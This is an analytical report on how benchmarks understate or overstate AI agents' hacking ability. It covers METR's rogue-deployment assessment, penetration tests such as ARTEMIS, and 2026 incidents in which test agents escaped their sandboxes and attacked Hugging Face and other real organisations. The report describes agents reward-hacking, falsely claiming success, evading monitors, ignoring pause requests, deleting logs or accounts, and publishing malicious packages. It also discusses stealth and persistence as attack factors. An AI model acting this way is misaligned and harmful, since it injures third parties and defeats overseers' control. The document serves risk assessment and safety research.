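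Contamination also means something different for attacks. Remembering old bug fixes inflates a model's score as a measure of finding new flaws, and it is of little use to a software company, whose own bugs are new. But it is part of the real threat to unpatched systems, because a criminal can use a remembered exploit against any company that hasn't updated its software.

### Why it may matter more

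Some of the changes that METR's maintainers rejected didn't work properly, and an attacker would care about similar failures, such as an exploit that works on the evaluator's machine but crashes the victim's server. An exploit that succeeds half the time and crashes its target the other half can still pass a capture-the-flag test. Such an exploit would be good enough for a criminal with many possible victims, but probably not for a spy with only one.

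The usual tests don't score stealth, just as they don't score code quality. In METR's small first study, the agent's passing changes were about as badly documented and formatted as its failing ones. If stealth is similarly unrelated to success at exploitation, a high CTF score is almost no evidence of it. The AgentCyberRange results are consistent with this, since agents got past antivirus software but kept triggering honeypots. But METR's point about elicitation also applies here, since instructions to stay quiet might fix part of the problem.

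Thoroughness also matters more once the attacker is inside, because a single forgotten log file may expose the intrusion, whereas getting in takes only one unpatched copy of a bug. An agent working alone would have to notice the omission itself. The agents in Xuan's study wrongly reported many requirements as finished, and an attacking agent that made the same mistake about deleting logs would leave evidence without knowing it.

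Some attack software also has to be maintained. A group that keeps access to a network for months has to update its tools as the victim's systems change, and several people may work on the same code. Unreadable and untested code causes such a group much the same trouble as it causes an open-source project.

The software results are therefore a poor basis for discounting cyber scores by half, or by any other fixed amount. METR's figure reflects the standards of three Python projects, and even among those the gap ranged from 18 to 43 points. Most of the faults that maintainers object to don't matter in a single exploit against an unmonitored machine, but qualities that the tests don't score could decide whether a long operation against an alert defender succeeds.

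METR's method could measure this more directly. Experienced penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, could review records of successful attacks by agents and humans without knowing which were which, and judge whether each would have worked against a monitored company. The human attacks would provide a baseline, as the 47 human fixes did for METR. There appears to be no published study of this kind.

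## Vague instructions and open-ended assignments

Each SWE-bench issue describes one problem in one project, and a maintainer has already decided it is worth fixing. An agent attacking a company might get a single sentence of instructions and have to work out the rest. Researchers have measured how well agents perform when instructions are incomplete, and METR has given agents open-ended challenges that call for judgement. Agents do far better on long jobs when they can check their progress.

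### Instructions with something missing

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) isolates the effect of unclear instructions by changing only their wording while keeping the system and the correct, safe action fixed. It uses 69 families of DevOps tasks (running and updating live software), all based on incidents. The instructions vary in how clearly they state the aim, how precisely they identify the target and how much damage the action could do. A program checks whether the agent did the right thing, acted on the wrong target or did more than the instruction covered. If the agent took no action, the researchers record whether it asked a question, refused, put the action off or returned nothing.

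The study covered five configurations of the coding agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target ambiguous. Signs that an action could do widespread damage had little effect on what they did.

An attacker might not mind some of these errors. Shutting down too many machines is a failure in a maintenance task, but it might be useful for sabotage. Acting on the wrong target is a more serious problem in an intrusion, because the wrong machine may be a honeypot.

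Agents could avoid some wrong guesses by asking for information, but they seldom do. On *AM-Bench* (2026), agents in most scaffolds asked in 8.5 to 10.7% of cases. In one scaffold, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%, so a different scaffold might make agents ask more often. *AM-Bench* estimates that if agents had received the information they requested, their success rate would have risen by about 15 percentage points where the goal was unclear and by about 8 points where the context was unclear.

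*Asking What Matters* (2026) gave an agent 700 software issues with missing information and let it question a simulated user before starting work. Extra questions could waste the user's effort without improving the result, because some answers gave the agent only irrelevant or unusable information.

Some tests prompt the agent to ask clarifying questions. *ClarEval* (2026) rewrites clear coding problems as ambiguous ones and instructs the agent to ask about anything ambiguous. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the same 100 tasks from a simulated client, with a separate stage for questions before coding starts. These designs can show whether agents ask good questions, but they are weaker evidence of whether an agent would notice by itself that something is missing.

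An agent attacking a network alone has nobody to ask, so it has to find missing information or guess. Whoever launches the attack can easily state a precise goal ("steal the customer database"), but the agent still lacks context, such as where the database is and which machines have weaknesses. On AgentCyberRange, this kind of context raised GPT-5.5's score by about 15 percentage points.

### Messy tasks

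Unclear instructions are only one way real work is harder than a test. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also analyzes other kinds of "messiness", such as novel situations, limited resources and the need to coordinate in real time. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but their success rates rose equally fast over time in the messier and tidier halves of the task set.

Equal gains mean that agents were neither falling further behind on messy tasks nor catching up. The messiness score gives every feature the same weight, but in an intrusion, an irreversible mistake could matter far more than a limited resource.

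The difference seems to have persisted, since models were still weaker at work that calls for judgement in the November 2026 tests by Kinniment and colleagues. Progress on clearly defined tasks has meanwhile accelerated. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on such tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If progress on messy tasks has not sped up as much, the gap has widened since 2025. The original analysis can't show whether it has, because it covers no models from 2026.

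### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, tests agents on very long but precisely specified tasks. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the first results in April as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* asks the agent to rewrite an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, cryptography tools and interpreters (programs that run other programs). The agent can run the original any number of times, read its documentation and score its own version against visible tests. Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests, so the agent can't pass by copying out the expected outputs. A task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test.

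Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, at least six times the 50% time horizon of about 12 hours that METR estimated for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison favors the MirrorCode result, because a 50% horizon describes tasks that a model completes half the time and gotree is a single success. The human time is also only an estimate. Still, the difference suggests that a task's length is much less of an obstacle when the agent can keep checking its work.

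The scoring is stricter than most real uses would require. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a niche command for date annotations. Epoch AI considers them near-perfect, but they don't count as solving the task.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score at launch, 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. The 19-day run cost $2,600, whereas many software benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per task. Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

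Memorisation may have helped the models, because the programs are open-source and the original code was probably in their training data. But the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorised, so Epoch AI thinks memorisation was not the main cause of the results.

An attacker can create similar conditions for part of an operation. An agent that has identified a company's software can install its own copy and try to break it thousands of times without the company noticing. Inside the company's network, any attempt may raise an alarm, and the agent has no original to compare its results with. Success on MirrorCode is therefore better evidence of how well an agent could prepare an attack than of how well it could carry one out.

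### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR was given access to the companies' most capable internal models, the models' written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

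A rogue deployment resembles a long intrusion in most relevant respects. The agent has to choose its own steps, stay hidden from people who can investigate, and keep going after something fails. The main difference is that the agent starts inside the company, often with an employee's permissions.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests of AI agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Where progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting programs, finding vulnerabilities or making software faster, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse where the work required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of how an adversary would behave.

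METR relates this difference to "hill-climbing", which means making many small attempts, quickly seeing whether each one helped, and building on the best. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) quotes METR's finding that agents seemed much weaker where hill-climbing was "difficult or risky". Hill-climbing is difficult when feedback is slow or ambiguous, and risky when a failed attempt has consequences. It can be both during an intrusion into a monitored network, so cyber ranges without defenders test agents under conditions that suit them.

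The agents' mistakes were often basic. They encoded suspicious commands in ways that made them stand out more, and gave incoherent justifications. They also attracted attention by checking whether their sabotage had worked. Checking their work helps agents on MirrorCode, but here it could expose them.

METR's researcher inside Anthropic also collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around the company's monitoring. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling which were effective. With only 32 strategies, the test could miss a slight ability, because a judge who is right 60% of the time would get half or fewer right about one time in six. But an agent with that ability would still often choose badly.

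Agents have also shown poor judgement in business. Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of four runs. If it had an even chance of earning something in each run, it would fail all four only 6% of the time. Many people would also struggle to make money in four days, so the result would be more informative with a human comparison. In a separate experiment by Andon Labs, an AI running a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

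### Cheating and false reports of success

METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted reward hacking in about 80% of its runs. An agent that was supposed to speed up a program disabled the timer instead. Another agent, which had to recreate a program, tried to run the original in the background and present the results as the output of its own code. MirrorCode prevents this by scoring the agent's code on a separate system that doesn't contain the original.

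Agents also claim to have finished work they haven't done. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, cited by 80,000 Hours, the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for its predecessor. An attacking agent that does this would be an unreliable judge of its own progress, like the agents in Xuan's simulated company.

But some of what counts as cheating in a test would be useful in an attack. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account it was given had no credit left. It noted that the scorer checked only the output, searched online for a free model and used that instead. This broke the rules, but an evaluator who simply marks the run as failed would miss that the agent got past an obstacle without help.

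### What agents could start and what they could sustain

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could take about as much computing power as the employee they worked for could access, set up machines to run more agents and hide this from casual oversight. But they could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

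By analogy, an agent of that period might have managed a brief intrusion into a poorly watched network, but probably not a months-long campaign against a competent security team. The analogy is imperfect because an outside attacker doesn't start with an employee's permissions. An outside attacker also doesn't usually have to run its agents on the victim's computers, which makes the agents harder to shut down.

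The companies had some influence over what METR published. They could redact private information or quietly withdraw before approving release, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. These terms probably affected comparisons between companies more than the findings about what agents could do. METR tried not to invite such comparisons, and the findings draw partly on its own tests.

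The age of the findings is a bigger limitation. The assessment ended on 16 March 2026, and METR expected plausible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The March result is therefore a poor guide to how long models in autumn 2026 could sustain an operation.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI companies also have evidence from ordinary work, where nobody designed the tasks as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results according to how long the tasks would take a person.

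| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents finished fewer than half of even the shorter tasks unaided in October, although the best models' 50% time horizon on METR's tasks had passed 16 hours by May. Part of this gap comes from differences in how METR and OpenAI measure. METR's human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than insiders, and an OpenAI researcher may step in when the agent would have succeeded alone. But the gap is so large that a time horizon measured on METR's tasks is a bad estimate of how much ordinary research an agent can do without help.

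Success fell less on longer tasks than Ord's rule, which assumes a constant failure rate, would predict. Doubling the length should have cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%, but agents completed 35% of the longer tasks. This may be because researchers hand over a long task only if it suits an agent.

The type of work also made a large difference. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the second result a 75% failure rate, although some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in. METR's account of hill-climbing doesn't easily explain the low success rate on inference and serving code, because engineers can test serving code for speed and correctness. Easy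 checking may help an agent but not be enough for it to succeed.

OpenAI's figures probably leave out some of the vaguest work. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the November estimates use the same method, they describe tasks whose results were relatively easy to judge. The earlier report also found that very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, so people were still making most of the decisions that an autonomous attacker would have to make itself.

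Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the earlier report involved at least one human intervention, so agents succeeded more than twice as often with help available as they did unaided. A criminal who occasionally corrects an agent could benefit in the same way.

The rise between March and October may overstate how much the agents improved. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

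Anthropic's agents have also taken on broader assignments. According to The Rundown AI, the company estimates that Claude led 26% of its model development work in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

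### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risk

AI companies use evidence about what agents can't do to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers the risk that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, cause catastrophic harm. Its argument starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to act undetected). The report lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

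Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Material missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

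METR's review was relatively lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could not check the company's measurements against other data. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the publication process. The reviewers were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

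This kind of argument depends on accurate tests of what models can't do. If a model fails a stealth test because of a small token budget or a poor scaffold, the company will underestimate the risk, and METR's reviewers had little confidence in the other protections. The company also needs new evidence for each stronger model, because better strategic judgement or stealth would remove METR's main reason for agreeing, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

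## Authorised tests on live networks

Researchers and government bodies have begun using AI agents as penetration testers on real systems, which contain flaws that no test designer planted and many irrelevant machines. In one test, an agent built on mid-2025 models outscored nine out of ten professionals. But the systems' owners had agreed to the tests, so the agents faced little of the resistance an intruder might meet.

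### Ten professionals and a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* tested human professionals and AI agents on a large university's computer science network. Gray Swan, a security company that employs some of the researchers, identifies the university as Stanford in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*. The network has about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets, seven of which are open to the public. Most of the machines run Unix, but there are also a few Windows computers and many smaller connected devices. The university scans for known flaws every month and requires stronger monitoring on its more sensitive systems.

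Each professional received $2,000 and a student-level account, and agreed to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses. The researchers also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns jobs to other agents, up to eight at a time in this study. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other rotated several supervising models and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the subordinate agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

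Every valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to detect and exploit. Participants who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it received no points for exploitation and were given a small penalty. The table compares the results with scores on Cybench, the collection of CTF challenges.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score | Rank of 15 | Cybench |
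|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | 1 | – |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 2 | – |
| Average professional | 7.1 | 6.9 | 61.2 | – | – |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 | 48.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 | – |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | 14 | 35% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 | 45.9% |

ARTEMIS's second place is a fragile result, because each agent had only one run. One of its critical findings seems to have been worth 16 points, and without it ARTEMIS would have come fourth. However, the one professional who beat ARTEMIS had scouted the network before the official start.

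The network was also not a hard target, since all ten professionals found at least one critical weakness, meaning one that gave them control of a system. Together they found 49 different weaknesses, but only one or two people noticed most of these, so ten hours was far too little for anyone to cover the whole network.

### What the CTF scores missed

On Cybench, GPT-5 did about equally well in ARTEMIS and in CyAgent, a simpler scaffold. The gap was 2.7 percentage points, or about one challenge. On the university network, GPT-5 scored nearly three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. The researchers attribute the difference to ARTEMIS improving planning and persistence, without adding security knowledge, and say that a puzzle on a single machine requires little planning or persistence. On the network, Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, each reporting that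 its work was complete.

The ranking of the models changed too. In CyAgent, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 11 points on Cybench but did slightly worse on the network. With one run each, this could be chance.

Refusals had an even larger effect than planning. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and another agent, MAPTA, with GPT-5 both refused the assignment and scored nothing. The same models never refused inside ARTEMIS, and Claude Sonnet 4 helped ARTEMIS take second place. An evaluator who had tested Claude Sonnet 4 only in Claude Code would have given it a zero.

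### False alarms and missed openings

The professionals submitted 71 findings, of which 69 were valid. ARTEMIS was wrong much more often. One version submitted two invalid findings out of 11, and the other submitted five out of 11, including a duplicate. ARTEMIS once reported that a default password had worked when the server had sent it back to the login page.

The scoring neither rewarded nor penalised false alarms, but in a real attack such mistakes could make the attack fail. Suppose an agent needs five correct beliefs in a row and never checks them. If 82% of its beliefs are right, as in the better version's reports, it gets all five right 37% of the time. If 55% are right, as in the other version's reports, it does so 5% of the time. These figures are too pessimistic for mistakes such as a wrong password, which the next step would expose, but more realistic for mistakes that produce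 no error message.

ARTEMIS also worked poorly with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control Windows machines through an unprotected remote-access page. ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same product and moved on. But its reliance on typed commands helped it break into an old server whose pages would not load in the professionals' browsers.

The researchers gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found, to test whether it lacked the skill to exploit what it had missed. It found each one at least once, but rarely with the vaguest hints. The researchers concluded that it had more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting one. On AgentCyberRange, by contrast, GPT-5.5 often failed even with such hints.

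### The cost of a finding

The study's summary compares a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour, so the saving on wages at that level of performance was negligible.

Agents look cheaper than professionals per valid finding. Over the ten counted hours, each valid finding cost about $30 with the GPT-5 version and $66 with the mixed version, compared with $290 for the professionals at the study's flat fee. The agents' costs exclude the researcher who watched every session and the IT staff member who monitored the network, though a criminal could operate without either.

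### Field evidence from newer models

The version of *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 reports the same results from the same models. Those models are now old. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, Kovacs (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten AISI's hardest simulated network. Rerunning the university test would not show how much agents have improved in the field, because the university has fixed the weaknesses and a new agent would face a different network. The researchers hope to build copies of such environments that later models can attack under the same conditions.

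*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, a more recent publication from the British government's AISI, describes a two-week exercise in which the institute used several 2026 models to attack a staging copy of its own research platform. The copy had the same defences as the live platform but no real data or users. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or steal credentials.

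The models found a five-step path that let one user reach other users' work without any action by the victims. AISI's engineers could follow the path but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

How much of this the models did alone depends on the method. AISI used three:

- A coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. This was easy to start and produced the most alarming reports, but many were exaggerated or wrong, and experienced engineers had to sort through them. It ended up taking more human time than the other two methods.
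- An agent probed the platform autonomously, after staff had built the test for it.
- A security researcher directed a model, approved each action before it ran and followed the best leads by hand.

The autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model both found the misconfiguration behind the path, so finding it did not require human direction. The £150 covers only tokens, not the time of the staff who prepared the test and checked the results.

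AISI compares the models only qualitatively. Every model found something worth fixing, and the most capable ones combined several flaws into longer attacks. Different models suited different methods. AISI doesn't name the models or give scores, so we can't tell whether their results on CTFs or ranges would have predicted how the models compared in this exercise.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports a larger exercise with less bearing on live attacks. Teams from nine government organisations used AI to search their public code for a month. They identified 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per weakness. Some were critical, including one that could have let an outsider run code on the automated system behind a key digital service. Others were already known or blocked by other safeguards. The centre found that with a well-designed process,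 many leading and near-leading models were about equally good at scanning code. As with ARTEMIS, the software around the model made a large difference.

The university study remains the better test of how agents cope with an unfamiliar live network, because staging copies and public code lack the clutter of 8,000 working machines.

### What permission changes

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, which removed much of the benefit of using a real network. The approvals may also have favoured the agents over the professionals, if the agents set off more warnings. Future studies could easily measure stealth by counting the approvals each participant needed.

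In AISI's exercise, the basic alerting tool missed the agents, but a more advanced system flagged some of their behaviour, such as repeated attempts to assume credentials. AISI doesn't report anyone trying to stop the agents. The exercise shows that a well-equipped organisation could have noticed the intrusion, but not whether it would have reacted in time.

Scope rules, by contrast, make agents look weaker. The university study's rules banned phishing, other deception of staff and attacks through outside suppliers, all of which a criminal could use. The study also had a ten-hour limit, whereas a normal penetration test takes one or two weeks.

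Owners have good reasons for such rules. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations that use AI to look for vulnerabilities to limit its actions and access, so that it doesn't leak information or disrupt their systems. At the university, a supervisor could end any session at once, and nobody observed an agent leaving the permitted area or doing anything unsafe. By contrast, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. But the agents at the university had instructions to avoid damage, so their behaviour doesn't show how often an attacker's agent would crash a server and give itself away.

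Threat-led penetration tests could fill part of the gap, because they imitate particular attackers and assess how well an organisation detects and responds to them. For now, however, these tests largely exclude autonomous agents. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 26 providers by the industry body CREST. Most already use AI in this work, but none of the 11 regulated providers that answered the relevant questions lets it carry out tests autonomously. Requiring a person to approve each action can also slow an attack, which makes it harder to judge how defenders would cope with an agent at full speed.

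Live tests also can't show what share of a real network's weaknesses an agent missed, because nobody knows how many there are. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) propose scoring agents against a list of known weaknesses that evaluators keep updating, and running each agent several times. Most of them work for Ethiack, a security firm with a commercial interest in how such agents are judged. Even so, repeated runs would have made the ARTEMIS ranking much more informative.

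### Why a weakness is not an operation

A penetration test can score each weakness separately. In the university study, nine unrelated weaknesses could earn as many points as nine that together led from a student account to the most sensitive records. AISI expects a real attack to involve dozens of linked steps, and each finding might supply one of those steps or none.

Some findings don't establish that an attack would work. The professional with the highest severity score reported 13 weaknesses, many of them outdated software with known flaws. Working backwards from the published difficulty ratings suggests that this person exploited about three of them. By the same calculation, the better version of ARTEMIS exploited at most seven of the nine weaknesses it reported. The rest might have been exploitable with more effort, or might have been impossible to exploit in practice.

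How participants followed up a discovery may matter more. The best professionals tended to use a new foothold to go deeper into the network, whereas ARTEMIS usually submitted its finding and moved on. That would be a serious fault in an intruder, but the assignment was to find and report weaknesses. The study therefore can't show whether ARTEMIS lacked the ability to go deeper or was sensibly following its instructions.

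AISI's five-step path is better evidence of operational skill, because each step depended on the others and the last one reached data that the attacker wasn't allowed to see. But the agent started with a researcher's access, and it didn't have to decide which data were worth stealing or keep its access for weeks. A criminal who only sells access to other criminals wouldn't need to choose data or keep access for weeks either.

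## Evaluations in 2026 that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had acted against organisations or people who, unlike the owners of the university and government systems, had not consented. The agents had started with specified tasks, but many got stuck, looked for another way to pass, and began open-ended operations against systems that nobody had prepared for the test. These accidents had no control group, but they show what agents did to real targets without a person directing them.

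### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI restarted a large set of tests based on ExploitGym, in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but some found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. By 11 July, they were running commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

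Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

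According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed as one system).

Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face also says, in a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents were inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half days. The first period is longer because it includes preparation on other systems. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent first extracted data from a Hugging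 Face server at about 04:40 on 11 July, 2.4 days before the last action Hugging Face recorded.

The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613 actions. About 28% of them came before 11 July, so the total overstates the activity inside Hugging Face. 11 July was the busiest day, with 7,677 actions, an average of more than five a minute.

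Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Failures can alert defenders, but thousands of them can also hide the few actions that work. Hugging Face described this problem, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. It needed AI tools to reconstruct the attack. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

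Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as driven from end to end by an autonomous system of AI agents. A few months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. That is no longer true, although nobody had intended to attack Hugging Face.

### Pooling the work of 700 agents

In the earlier calculations for long operations, a single agent had to complete every step. At Hugging Face, each step needed only one agent to find it, because that agent could then tell the others. Suppose an attack needs five discoveries and each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone would make all five about once in ten billion attempts. If the agents search independently and share what they find, the chance that at least one makes a given discovery is 99.9%, and the chance that the group makes all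 five is over 99%.

The benefit was smaller than this, because the agents ran on only two models and must have missed many of the same things. But the agents did develop the attack by sharing what they found. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them. The next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from a server, a second agent reproduced it, and hundreds of others switched to the attack. That afternoon, a third agent ran commands on a server. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined the attack.

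Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the other agents. Testing each agent alone can't measure what such a group could achieve.

However, the group was not well organised. Agents interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One of the main coordinators pursued the mistaken idea that Hugging Face's systems might be running the test's target programs. After Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, one agent mistook the resulting error for a sign of an overloaded server and decided to wait. It apparently didn't consider that someone had noticed the attack, which fits METR's earlier finding that agents are weak at understanding adversaries.

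The attack had already slowed by then. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. The attack's decline therefore doesn't show how far the agents could have gone.

The details of which agents led which are uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model, which had also powered some of the attackers, made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time. They warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The message count is more reliable because it comes from a copy of the message board.

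### Claude models and four real targets

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, and later found a seventh. The seven runs make up four incidents, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as severe.

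All four incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | How the run left the exercise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | It downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account |
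| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that it expected the fictional target to install | Fifteen real systems installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It broke into another company's systems, then recognised the company as real and stopped |
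| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | It gained administrator access to a stranger's machine and read personal information |

In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the fictional target without finding the flag. It then came across the real company and downloaded every user's email address within about 45 actions of starting on it. The exercise was much harder than the real system. This is only one company, and evaluators design exercises to challenge the best models, but it shows that a model that fails a hard test may still succeed against a real business.

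The first three incidents involved basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. This suggests that some real companies are monitored no better than a test range without defenders. In the Mythos 5 incident, however, the model published its package on PyPI, a public software library whose security systems removed it within an hour.

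Mythos 5 also ran into obstacles that capture-the-flag exercises rarely include. It chose its plan within its first 70 actions but needed more than 1,300 further actions to publish the software. Most of that effort went into registering an account, which required an email address. To get one, the model looked for a phone number, tried and failed to obtain money to pay for the number, and eventually found another provider. Everyday obstacles like these can delay an agent for hours, but Mythos 5 recovered from a long series of dead ends without human help and without abandoning its plan.

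### Attempts to deceive people at AISI

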